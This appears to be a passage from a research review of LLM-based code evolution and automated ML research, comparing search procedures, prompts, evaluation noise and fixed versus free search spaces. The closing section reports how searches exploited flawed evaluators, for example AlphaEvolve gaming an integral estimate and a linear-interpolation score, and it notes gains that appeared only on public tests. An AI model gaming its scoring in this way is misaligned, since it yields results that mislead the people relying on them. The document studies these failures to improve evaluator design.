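The factor of twenty somewhat overstates the value of the reformulation. The starting figure of 0.3523 came from a numerical search over the same coefficients, so there was very little left to find. Reaching 0.3482 also required a search for the best function in the larger class. But if 0.3521 is the best value the old formulation allows, as the four-way agreement suggests, no search within it could have produced 0.3482. The reformulation was a simple change in which people added terms to a sum, removing a restriction that other people had imposed. None of the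 systems could make this change, because it had to be made in the evaluator and not in the code they were allowed to write.

The 0.3482 bound is not a record either. Georgiev and colleagues note that mathematicians had already reached 0.32831 with a formulation based on Laguerre polynomials instead, and that unpublished work has since lowered the bound to 0.3102. The step from 0.3523 to 0.32831 is about six times the improvement that Gideoni and colleagues obtained. People again supplied the better formulation, and when Georgiev and colleagues later ran AlphaEvolve on it too, they prompted it to search over the positions of the polynomial's double roots.

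Gideoni and colleagues checked the idea on three more problems, this time by making the search space smaller:

- They capped the radius of each of the 26 circles at 0.1, when good packings use radii up to about 0.13. All three methods fell to a total of 2.514, from about 2.64.
- They limited the function in the second autocorrelation inequality to ten steps. ShinkaEvolve reached 0.868 and the simple methods 0.867, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.896.
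- They put the same limit on Erdős's minimum overlap problem. All the methods ended at 0.3824, which is worse than the best known value of 0.3809.

These tests are less informative than the uncertainty inequality, because excluding the best answers is bound to lower the score. They do show how closely the three methods agree in a small space where all of them can reach the best available score. The uncertainty inequality is the only case in which the team widened a space and measured the benefit.

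### Hints in the prompt

People can also help a search by telling the model what to try. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem states the best known total, recommends particular optimisation routines, and suggests placing circles at the corners and making the central ones larger. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with a minimal one, keeping everything else the same. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing in all three runs with the hints and in one of the three without them.

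With only six runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the hints made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, three of those successes would fall in the group with hints one time in five. Still, the result shows how easily an unequal prompt could make one search procedure look better than another, and the team found that many papers do compare systems with different prompts.

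The same hints lowered the simple methods' scores, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for conditioned sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that someone wrote the prompt after watching ShinkaEvolve's mistakes, so its hints address errors that other methods make less often. Independent sampling did benefit from a different kind of help. In an earlier version of the study, it found the best known packing within 1,000 samples when the team gave it a function that computes the largest possible radii exactly.

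In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) also removed the hints and starting code from the circle problem, and their method reached the same best score. On Erdős's problem, removing the starting code clearly hurt the results. So whether human hints help depends on the problem and the method.

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, tested giving the search more help, in the form of working code. The task was to write an algorithm that finds the best input to an unknown function by trying different inputs. Their search procedure is very simple. It keeps only the best program so far and asks the model either to refine it or to write a new one. But it starts with one of five established algorithms, and at every tenth step it asks the model to refine one of those five instead.

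Huang and colleagues compared the simple search with known algorithms to six other methods, including ShinkaEvolve, on two sets of problems with three language models. Each method could propose 100 algorithms. The simple search had the best average rank in five of the six combinations of problem set and model. When they removed the best of the five examples, its performance dropped sharply.

The setup differed between the methods, because the six rivals started from a plain random-search program while this method was given five algorithms as examples. The rivals might have done as well or better with the same five algorithms, so the result can't show that their search procedures are useless. It does show that good examples can matter more than a more elaborate search. On one set of 23 problems the help was quite specific, because the method was given the five algorithms with the best published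 results on each problem. On the other set, all 24 problems shared the same five algorithms, and the method still came first with all three models.

Huang and colleagues also traced which parts of a prompt most influenced the code that six open models wrote. The example code and the short instruction to refine or invent mattered most, and the earlier program's score mattered very little. This may help explain why conditioned sampling does well even with randomly chosen examples, since a working program still gives the model something to build on.

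### Competitions and noisy scores

Gideoni and colleagues repeated their comparison on ten past machine learning competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictor. This time they compared the sampling methods with AIDE, a code-evolution system designed for such competitions, and gave each method 24 hours on one graphics processor. Conditioned sampling did better than AIDE on six of the ten competitions, while independent sampling did better on only two. Conditioned sampling and AIDE both beat the median human entrant on eight.

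In this test, the simple methods' first attempts almost never ran, because competition data contain many small quirks. The team therefore added a step in which the model read the error messages and repaired each program until it worked, and this feedback was evidently essential. AIDE is simpler than ShinkaEvolve, so the test provides less evidence about elaborate systems than the mathematical problems do.

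Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. Each method generated only 50 programs per problem, which may have been too few for ShinkaEvolve, because it builds on earlier attempts one step at a time and often edits only part of a program. Independent sampling starts afresh with every program, so a poor early idea does less harm.

The team's other test concerned agentic scaffolds, the multi-step question-answering programs whose design Hu and colleagues wanted to automate. Each search method designed scaffolds for AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, and scored each scaffold by running it three times on the 2024 questions. The team then tested each method's best scaffold on the 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent for every search method. A hand-written scaffold that asks the model five or ten times and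 takes the most common answer lost only about 5 per cent, and did better than all the automated designs on the 2025 questions.

The search methods had largely picked lucky scaffolds. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes about 60 runs per question to reduce the standard deviation of a scaffold's measured accuracy to half a percentage point. With three runs, the standard deviation is about 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds were all equally good, the highest-scoring one would on average score about 5 points above its true accuracy by luck alone. Even majority voting lost 5 per cent, probably because the 2025 questions were harder. Together, these two effects would produce a drop of about the observed size.

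After ten runs per question, the apparent differences between the search methods vanished. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat a run of independent sampling's scaffold 49 per cent of the time. The team then kept the search the same and changed the evaluation, giving every scaffold a quick test and retesting the best fifth more thoroughly. This helped more than changing the search method had. Independent sampling now found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

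### What the edits change

Final scores don't show how a search reached them. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 complete runs from four systems (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA) with five language models. Six of the 16 tasks were in mathematics and ten came from programming contests. Each run had 100 steps, and the runs produced more than 10,000 programs in total.

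A language model labelled every edit with one or more of nine types: tuning numbers, refining an existing routine, replacing a core part of the algorithm, adding a component, making the code faster, fixing a bug, removing code, reorganising code, and adding or dropping an outside library. A person independently labelled 200 edits, and the model's set of labels matched the person's exactly on about three quarters of them.

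Edits that tuned numbers were the most common but not the most likely to raise the score. The odds of improvement were about 3.6 times as high for edits that changed libraries, and about 1.6 times as high for edits that made the code faster or replaced a core part. The library figure comes from only 104 edits, and the model and the human labeller agreed least about this type.

Much of the search effort was also wasted. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines of code added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, often only five steps before. A typical winning program was just six edits away from the initial program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems, so most of the 100 steps went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result.

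Pelleriti and colleagues then asked how much of the improvement came from tuning. They think of a program as a structure $s$ with a list of adjustable numbers $\theta$, such as step sizes and numbers of repetitions. For a structure $s_0$ taken from the middle of a run, the best score that tuning alone can reach is

$$f^*_{\text{BO}}(s_0) = \max_{\theta} f(s_0(\theta)),$$

and any amount by which the run's final best score exceeds this is a sign that later changes of structure mattered.

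To estimate it, they had a language model choose up to eight numbers in the program and propose a range for each. Bayesian optimisation then tried 24 settings, eight at random and 16 based on earlier results. This tuning improved the scores of 22 of 36 mid-run programs. For 15 mid-run programs, they also compared the tuned score with the run's final best score, and tuning matched or beat it in 13. In one Heilbronn run, 100 steps of evolution reached 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

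The test shows that the later part of these runs was an inefficient way to adjust numbers, and that 24 evaluations by a standard method would usually have done as well. It covers only mathematical tasks. Because the tuning began with structures that evolution had already found, the test doesn't show that tuning the initial program could have reached the same score.

Some of the gains on the contest problems appeared only on the public tests, which the search uses, and not on the private tests, which the contest organisers use for the final ranking. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the winning programs of 30 runs on the private tests. In nine runs the private result got worse while the public score improved, and in three of those the private rating fell by more than 200 points. On one problem OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private rating points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 despite a better public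 score, so a comparison based on public scores alone would have counted both as successes.

### Why FunSearch needed evolution

These results seem to conflict with FunSearch's ablation, in which the version without evolution never found the complete set. One likely reason is that FunSearch's prompt showed the model earlier functions but didn't describe the problem. As *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* (2024) points out, such prompts also suit models that can only continue code. Information about the problem could reach the model only through the choice of earlier functions, and without evolution there was no such choice. The prompts in the 2026 comparison, by contrast, state the task and include the checking code.

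The candidate programs also differ in how much searching they do themselves. A FunSearch candidate only assigns a score to each vector, and the fixed skeleton uses those scores to build a solution. For the nine mathematical problems, a candidate can contain its own optimiser and run it for five minutes, so a single program from the model may already run thousands of trials. An outer search has less to add when each program already contains a good search.

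The third difference is the strength of the model. FunSearch used Codey, which was much weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and there is newer evidence that weaker models benefit more from evolution. In *CodeEvolve*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) ran their system with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, and compared the full system with a simpler evolutionary search and with a version that always started from the same prompt and program. The full system produced the best single result on every problem and the best average on most. For 32 circles in a square, it was the only version to beat AlphaEvolve's score.

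The choice of system mattered too. With the same small model and matched budgets, ShinkaEvolve averaged 2.476 on the 26-circle problem and Assumpção and colleagues' system averaged 2.636. This gap is far larger than any seen on the problem with Gemini 2.5. The comparison used three runs per system, and developers usually know best how to set up their own software, but the result is still evidence against the claim that search procedures hardly matter.

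However, a small model may not need all of these components. Beck and colleagues tested a method that keeps only the best program so far and repeatedly asks the model to edit it, with no archive, islands or attempt to keep the programs varied. With gpt-oss-20b, another small open model, it reached 2.635983 on the 26 circles, slightly above AlphaEvolve's result. Making every edit to the original program instead did worse on the circles but equally well on a problem about sums and differences of sets.

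The simple method used about 7,000 programs to find its record packing, whereas Assumpção and colleagues' system passed AlphaEvolve's score after roughly 900 calls to its model. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that elaborate search can need fewer samples even where it doesn't lead to a better answer. This would matter most when each evaluation takes a lot of time or compute.

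The language model's own contribution is still unknown. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 models for all three methods on the mathematical problems. This was necessary for a fair test of the search procedure, but it leaves out any comparison between models. Assumpção and colleagues swapped models within their system on the 32-circle problem. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini all reached the same best score of 2.93957, and gpt-oss-20b matched it with a longer run. A problem whose top score is this easy to reach can't show much about the models. Measuring their contribution would require running a plain method, such as independent sampling, with models of very different strength on problems that none of them can solve completely.

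## Free code editing against fixed lists in neural network design

Neural network training scripts allow the most direct comparison between free code editing and a fixed list. Researchers can give the same script to an agent that may rewrite it and to an ordinary search that only chooses values for the script's settings, then compare their scores after the same amount of training. Much of this work uses Karpathy's autoresearch, which is small enough to run on a single GPU.

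### What the agent may edit in autoresearch

In autoresearch, the agent may change anything in one training script, and each experiment lasts five minutes. The language model it tries to improve has about 50 million weights. The agent keeps a change if the trained model predicts unseen text better than before, and otherwise goes back to the previous version. The score is in bits per byte:

$$\text{bpb} = \frac{-\sum_{i} \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{B}.$$

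Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $i$ (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it, and $B$ is the length of the text in bytes. Better predictions give a lower score. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps scores comparable between models with different vocabulary sizes.

The agent may not change the training data, the evaluation code, the time limit, the tokenizer that divides text into tokens, or a few constants such as the maximum length of the passages the model reads. The blog techntrek (2026) notes that the agent also may not install new software packages.

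Because of the time limit, a faster machine does more training in each experiment. Karpathy points out that the agent therefore finds the best model for the machine it runs on, and that people can't compare scores across machines. Jain and colleagues report scores around 2.7 for this task, while other studies start near 1.0. Hardware is unlikely to explain such a large gap, which is another reason to leave their results aside.

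### Fourteen settings against the whole script

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested whether an ordinary search over a fixed list would do as well as the agent. They made the list with a program that extracted every constant with an all-caps name and a plain value from the training script. It found 14: the network's depth, width ratio and attention-head size, two batch sizes, four learning rates, the weight decay, three settings for the learning-rate schedule, and the pattern of short-range and long-range attention across the layers.

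The extraction was automatic, but people still influenced the list. Ferreira and colleagues set the ranges by hand, such as 4 to 24 layers. Karpathy had already chosen which values to name at the top of the script, as programmers usually do with values they expect to change.

The study compared nine methods. Each had 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor and ran three times with different random seeds. Four were classical:

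- random search;
- TPE, which learns which values are common among good configurations and rare among bad ones;
- SMAC, which predicts scores with a collection of decision trees;
- CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud and gradually moves and reshapes the cloud towards better scores.

Four more methods used a language model. Two were versions of LLAMBO, which uses the model to predict scores within Bayesian optimisation. In the third, an agent proposed values for the 14 settings, and in the fourth, an agent rewrote the script. The ninth method, Centaur, is a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model.

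The main scores are below. Qwen3.5-27B is an open model with 27 billion weights.

| Method | What it may change | Best score, average of three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting script | nothing | 0.991 | |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |
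| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | whole script | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| Agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | whole script | 0.9826 | 0.0004 |
| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | whole script | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| Hybrid, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 0.0005 |
| Hybrid, Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

Qwen3.5-27B clearly did better when it could edit the whole script. It improved the starting score by almost 0.01, compared with less than 0.001 with the fixed list. The difference is about twice the standard deviation of the free-editing runs.

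The list did contain good designs, since TPE used the same 14 settings and reached 0.9768, well ahead of what Qwen achieved when it could edit the whole script. Even random search beat the agent that was limited to the list. That agent hardly explored. With every setting rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it moved an average distance of 0.057 between consecutive trials, while TPE moved 0.413. The result suggests that this model searches better when it edits code than when it proposes numbers, but it doesn't show that the list is a worse search space.

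How well free editing works also depends on the model. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters gained nothing from it, ending at 0.9910. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote scripts that failed in about 90% of trials.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that free editing falls short of classical search even with Claude Opus 4.6. But with three runs each, Opus and TPE are tied, since the gap between them is 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard deviation of either. The gap between Qwen and TPE is larger, though no larger than the standard deviation of Qwen's runs. The best CMA-ES run reached 0.9741 and the worst 0.9829, so a single run might have put CMA-ES ahead of both TPE and Opus or behind both.

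A tie still favours TPE in practice, because TPE needs no language model and the study excluded the time the models took to respond. Opus 4.6's successors may do better, although a stronger model did not always help here, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored no better than Qwen.

### The hybrid that won inside the list

In Centaur, CMA-ES chooses the settings in about 70 per cent of trials. In the rest, the language model receives CMA-ES's proposal, along with the centre, size and shape of the distribution it samples from, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. The model can replace the proposal with its own, and nearly always does. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed long-range attention in every layer and a batch size of 61. The model changed these to short-range attention, which uses less memory, and a batch size of 64, which suits the hardware better.

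With Opus, the hybrid had the best average score in the study. Its lead of 0.0029 over TPE is larger than either method's standard deviation. The language model was useful mainly when used occasionally, since giving Qwen 80 per cent of the trials worsened the hybrid's score to 0.9902. Ferreira and colleagues also say that a model with 0.8 billion weights is enough to outperform every classical method, but its margin over TPE was 0.0002, which is another tie.

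The hybrid can choose only from the 14 settings, so the best design in the study was one that the list allowed. No agent with access to the whole script matched it on average. For this script and budget, the fixed list did not limit the results. Karpathy's script already contained a modern network and optimiser, which may have left more to gain from tuning than from new code. Ordinary tuning also usually did as well as further edits late in code evolution.

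### Do agents change the architecture or tune numbers?

Karpathy has acknowledged that without more specific instructions, the agent mostly does something close to hyperparameter tuning. But *Beneath the Diff* (2026) records edits to the optimiser, architecture, data handling and regularisation (measures against overfitting) in the first 60 or so experiments of an autoresearch run. One edit changed an optimiser constant from 0.95 to 0.97. Another replaced the network's normalisation layers with a different type, which none of the 14 settings could do, though the replacement was a standard component. The paper focuses on later stages of such runs, when the edits narrow to a few kinds.

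In the largest study of whether agents search over architectures, the agents did not edit network code at all. Xiaoyi Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video. Two agents, one using Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed the experiments over 27 days. They did so by filling in a configuration file with choices from lists that a person had written:

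- six backbones, which are pretrained networks that turn video frames into features;
- five encoders, which combine the features over time;
- four ways of summarising the result;
- three loss functions;
- several options for the batch size, the learning-rate schedule, the length of the video clip and the length of training.

That makes 108,000 combinations, before counting settings such as the learning rate that can take any value in a range.

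Differences between architectures accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in scores, and differences in settings within an architecture for 6 per cent. On a second collision dataset, architecture accounted for 75 per cent. Li concludes that the agents were doing genuine architecture search, but these percentages mostly reflect how much the options on the list differ. The best 100 experiments all used a backbone called V-JEPA 2, and 92 of the worst 100 used versions of another called DINOv3. Any search that tried both would have shown that the choice mattered a great deal, and the person who wrote the list had included V-JEPA 2.

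Li also compared the agents with random search. After 50 experiments, the agents' best average precision (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.985, against 0.965 for random search. But Li started counting the agents' experiments after the last of several bug fixes, when the agents could already learn from thousands of earlier results, while random search started with none. Both scores are also hard to reconcile with the paper's table of best configurations, where the top score is 0.9245.

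### Settings only, random architectures and free editing

A more informative experiment comes from Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, who adapted autoresearch to a model with 8.6 million weights. The model learned to predict one of three kinds of sequence: SMILES strings, which describe molecules in a short code, protein sequences, or English text. Wijaya compared four conditions:

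- **Unchanged script:** one run with the default network and settings.
- **Settings only:** the agent edits the script, but its instructions forbid any change to the architecture.
- **Free editing:** the agent may change both architecture and settings.
- **Random architectures:** a program draws the depth, width, number of attention heads, activation function and type of attention from a list, and leaves the other settings at their defaults.

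The agent was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. Every search ran for about 100 experiments, and Wijaya repeated each condition three to five times. The total gain from free editing then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{b_{\text{default}} - b_{\text{free}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(b_{\text{default}} - b_{\text{settings}})}_{\text{settings}} + \underbrace{(b_{\text{settings}} - b_{\text{free}})}_{\text{architecture}},$$

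where each $b$ is the average best score in bits per byte.

On English text, the unchanged script scored 1.153, the settings-only agent 1.147 and the free-editing agent 1.123, so permission to change the architecture accounted for 81 per cent of the gain. On molecules, the settings-only agent finished ahead, improving the score from about 0.596 to 0.581, while the free-editing agent reached 0.586. Wijaya calls architecture search counterproductive there because it uses up experiments on unnecessary changes. The settings-only agent improved significantly faster, but the difference in final scores could easily be chance. On proteins, the scores were too close to tell the conditions apart.

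The English result is better evidence for free editing than anything in Ferreira and colleagues' study, because the same agent did much better when it could change the architecture. But the 81 per cent may be higher than the share of the gain that required free code editing, because Wijaya counts depth, width and attention pattern as architecture. All three are on Ferreira and colleagues' list of 14 settings, so a fixed list might have captured part of the gain.

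The random-architecture condition is closer to older NAS, and the evidence for the agent is weaker there. On English text, the free-editing agent did not improve significantly faster than random draws from the short list, even though the agent could also tune the settings. With only three random runs and five agent runs, the comparison could have missed a real advantage. On molecules, the agent did beat the random draws.

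Some of the agent's changes were certainly outside the random list. Four of them helped on all three kinds of sequence:

- sharing one set of keys and values among all the attention heads, which saves memory;
- adding gates to the layers between the attention layers;
- learning a separate scale for each layer's contribution;
- feeding extra information about each token into every layer instead of every second one.

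Wijaya notes that the first two were already well established in language models. Someone who knew the literature could have put them on a list beforehand. Nobody had to with free editing, because the model had already learned about them.

Wijaya also checked whether five minutes of training is enough to judge an architecture by training 20 architectures on molecules for both five minutes and two hours. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.54, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Short runs can therefore identify large improvements, but they often rank similar designs in the wrong order.

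### When a model also writes the training recipe

AgentNAS, by Jeong and colleagues, uses a language model to write the search space. It begins with free code editing, and the model also chooses how to train the networks. For einspace, people set both the grammar and the training recipe. AgentNAS's large lead over einspace could therefore come from its networks or its training recipes.

To separate the two, Jeong and colleagues retrained the AgentNAS networks with einspace's recipe. The figures below are percentage errors, except for Darcy Flow, where they are relative errors.

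| Task | einspace | AgentNAS network, einspace recipe | AgentNAS network, AgentNAS recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 66.37 | 58.83 | 38.71 |
| NinaPro | 6.37 | 8.50 | 8.04 |
| Darcy Flow | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| Language | 2.08 | 1.81 | 0.49 |
| CIFARTile | 37.24 | 17.99 | 8.48 |
| Chesseract | 38.14 | 30.79 | 31.39 |

With the same recipe, AgentNAS still wins four of the six tasks. It keeps about two thirds of its lead on CIFARTile and all of it on Chesseract, but loses most of its lead on Spherical and Language and falls behind einspace on Darcy Flow. The recipe also mattered a great deal in the DARTS space. This test slightly disadvantages AgentNAS, which chose its networks by how well they performed with its own recipes.

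A second test also suggests that changing the architecture matters. Jeong and colleagues took the first network the model proposed and spent 160 evaluations improving only its recipe. On CIFARTile, this lowered the error from 69.64 to 57.23 per cent, while changing both the network and the recipe lowered it to 11.20. Changing both was better on five of the six tasks. It seems that tuning the recipe can improve a good network a lot but can't make up for a poor one.

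AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of 17 tasks, usually from a single run. Seven of the tasks come from a benchmark called Unseen NAS, where the model did not know what the data represented. The best of six older NAS methods beat AgentNAS on four of those seven. On CIFARTile, for example, the best older method had an error of 7.72 per cent. Taking the best of six for each task gives the older methods an advantage. AgentNAS won the other three, which are the three tasks that the benchmark's makers consider nearly impossible to design for from expert knowledge. Three of the four it lost involve small images, the kind of data for which people designed most NAS search spaces. Model-written search spaces seem to help most on tasks for which people have not already built good ones.

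### ASI-Arch and linear attention

A standard transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Linear attention replaces this record with a fixed-size summary. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that linear attention designs differ mainly in what the summary stores and how the network updates and reads it. An agent that writes code can invent a new rule for any of these, whereas a fixed list contains only rules somebody thought of in advance.

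Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, used a system called ASI-Arch to design neural networks. Its researcher, engineer and analyst agents proposed designs, tested them and studied the results. After 1,773 experiments, the team reported 105 state-of-the-art architectures. It used the human designs DeltaNet and Mamba2 for comparison, and its best architecture improved on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 does.

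*ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports almost the same relative gain for another system on the same problem, and gives Mamba2's lead over DeltaNet as 0.34 points. The best machine-made design was therefore about one point better than DeltaNet. The system started with about 150 notes from 100 papers on linear attention and related designs, so its search drew heavily on human research.

Beating two human designs is a real achievement, but it does not show what free code editing added. A simple search that recombined mechanisms from those 100 papers might also have beaten DeltaNet by a point. The best of 1,773 experiments will also have scored well partly by luck. Another team could provide a convincing check by retraining the winning designs several times at a larger size, alongside the best recent human designs and the winners of a fixed-list search.

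### Newer agents on the same script

In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 48 hours to improve the autoresearch script. Their system, Arbor, keeps a tree of hypotheses. A coordinating agent decides which branch to pursue, short-lived agents test one idea each, and the coordinator records what they learned.

The script started with a loss of 1.098. Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, lowered it to 1.033, and Arbor reached 1.028 with the same underlying model, Opus 4.6. Codex with GPT-5.5 reached only 1.083. Each loss is an average over two random seeds that the agents did not use during the search. Free editing by a single agent lowered the loss by 0.065, and the hypothesis tree lowered it by another 0.005, which fits the earlier evidence that elaborate search procedures add little. The study did not include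 a fixed-list search, so we can't tell how much of the 0.065 ordinary tuning would have achieved.

On a second task, the agents had to improve an optimiser that people had already tuned carefully. The starting version needed 3,325 training steps to reach a target loss. Codex made no progress, Claude Code reduced the number to 3,287.5, and Jin and colleagues' system reduced it to 3,237.5, which is 2.6 per cent fewer than the starting version.

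The largest published improvement to autoresearch comes from the company Recursive, which announced the results of its automated research system in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). According to AI Engineer's summary of the company's talk (2026), dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had brought the score down to 0.9372 bits per byte. Recursive's system lowered it to 0.9109, and its model reached the earlier score 1.3 times as fast.

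One of the system's changes used hashed embeddings of bigrams and trigrams. Each run of two or three neighbouring tokens maps to a row in a table of learned numbers, and the network mixes that row into its attention layers, which gives it direct information about common phrases. No values of the 14 settings could produce such a table.

Both scores are also far below 0.9739, the best average in Ferreira and colleagues' study. The hardware may differ, and the budgets certainly do, so this is not a controlled comparison. Even so, the drop from 0.9739 to 0.9109 is more than three times the total gain over the starting script in that study. This is the best sign so far that code editing, with enough effort, can go well beyond what the fixed list allows.

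A human contributor had already introduced hashed bigram embeddings in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. Recursive's system extended the idea from two tokens to three and used it in a different part of the network.

### What held up at larger scale

Karpathy ran an early test of whether such improvements carry over to larger models. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 helpful changes. The *Leaderboard* for nanochat, Karpathy's training project, reports that the agent worked on a 12-layer model and that the changes transferred easily to a 24-layer one. The time to match GPT-2, a well-known model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Over five repeat runs, the new model's average score was comfortably above GPT-2's.

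The previous entry on the same leaderboard cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, mainly because a contributor found a better training dataset. That gain was more than twice as large in percentage terms, but the agent in autoresearch may not change the dataset.

For a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the code of the NanoGPT speedrun, and the time fell again, to 1.65 hours. Much of the work was still tuning, but two of the helpful changes added new pieces of architecture. The smear gate mixes information from the previous token into the current one, and backout lets the network remove some of an earlier layer's output before it makes its prediction. No combination of the 14 listed settings could have produced either change, and both helped in a model larger than the one in autoresearch.

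But people had already invented both. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* had listed them among the contest's improvements months before Karpathy released autoresearch. The agent could read someone else's code, pick out a promising idea and make it work in a different program. That is useful, and a fixed-list search can't do it, though a person could have added the two ideas to the list.

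Agents have found designs that the fixed lists could not express, and some of those designs held up in a model twice as deep. The public evidence does not yet include a clear case where the agent also came up with the idea. Recursive's trigram embeddings and ASI-Arch's attention mechanisms are the best candidates, and the most important test for both is training at a much larger size. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which reports runs of up to eight days by 18 leading models on a version of the speedrun, leaves open whether methods from such contests scale. Some methods do scale. A person invented the Muon optimiser for the NanoGPT speedrun, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2, one of the largest open models.

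## Who writes the evaluator, and what happens when it is wrong

In both autoresearch and AlphaEvolve, the system may rewrite a program but not the code that scores it. The scoring code matters a lot because a system free to write any program can produce one that scores well without doing what people wanted.

This was a smaller problem in NAS, where every cell, good or bad, was part of a working network. Weight sharing could rank a cell wrongly, but anyone who doubted the ranking could train the network in full and measure its accuracy. Free code isn't guaranteed to work. Suppose a person wants a fast program for sorting lists of numbers. Their evaluator times each candidate and checks that the output is in increasing order, but they forget to check that it contains the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would pass and get an excellent score.

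If $g(a)$ is the value that a candidate really has for the person, the evaluator's score is

$$f(a) = g(a) + e(a),$$

where $e(a)$ is the evaluator's error. Widening the search space can only raise the best available $f$, but the increase may come from $e$ and not from $g$. Repeated scoring doesn't help either. It averages out luck, but the empty list gets the same wrong score every time.

### Writing and repairing evaluators for 67 problems

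Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. People had to set up each problem and its scoring, but this usually took a few hours at most.

Part of the work is finding a score that guides the search. One problem asks for seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1, each touching all the others. The obvious score is the number of touching cylinders, but that gives no credit for cylinders that nearly touch. The team instead minimised

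$$\sum_{i<j} (2 - d_{ij})^2,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the axes of cylinders $i$ and $j$, which is 2 when they touch. AlphaEvolve brought this sum down to about $10^{-23}$ in two hours. With eight cylinders it never got below 0.003, which suggests that eight is impossible.

Some of the evaluators had flaws that the search exploited. In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated an integral of it numerically. The search always ended up with wildly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because the estimate was wrong. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with a fixed step width. Narrowing the search space in this way would fix the evaluator.

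Another mistake occurred in a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of the pairs. The task was to find the smallest share of all possible triangles that a large graph can contain if it has a share $\rho$ of all possible edges. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each giving one point on a chart of triangles against edges. The evaluator joined neighbouring points on the chart with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which the search tried to minimise. This area soon fell below the area under the true curve, which mathematicians had already worked out.

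The straight lines between points caused the error. A graph with half of all possible edges need not contain any triangles, and one with two thirds of them must contain at least 2/9 of all possible triangles. Halfway between, where the share of edges is $\rho = 7/12$, a straight line gives 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119. The true curve lies above the line, and the search had placed its points so that the lines missed as much of the area under the curve as possible. Georgiev and colleagues replaced the lines with a bound that always holds: raising the share of edges by $\delta$ raises the minimum share of triangles by at most $3\delta$. The new score could overestimate the area but never underestimate it, and the search then converged on the correct curve.

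The team caught this mistake because somebody had already solved the problem. On an open problem, a score slightly better than the record would have looked like a discovery.

Safer evaluators often take more work or more computing time. For some problems, the team wrote a fast evaluator that uses rounded arithmetic and a slower one that uses exact fractions. Another problem is to find the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of small movements, so the team wrote code that computes a guaranteed lower bound on the volume. AlphaEvolve's best shape has a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

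An evaluator can also be correct but too narrow. In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the task is to cover most of an $n \times n$ grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible. The prompt asked for a method that works for every $n$, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found methods that are optimal for all perfect squares, but when the team tested one of them on other sizes, the results were inconsistent.

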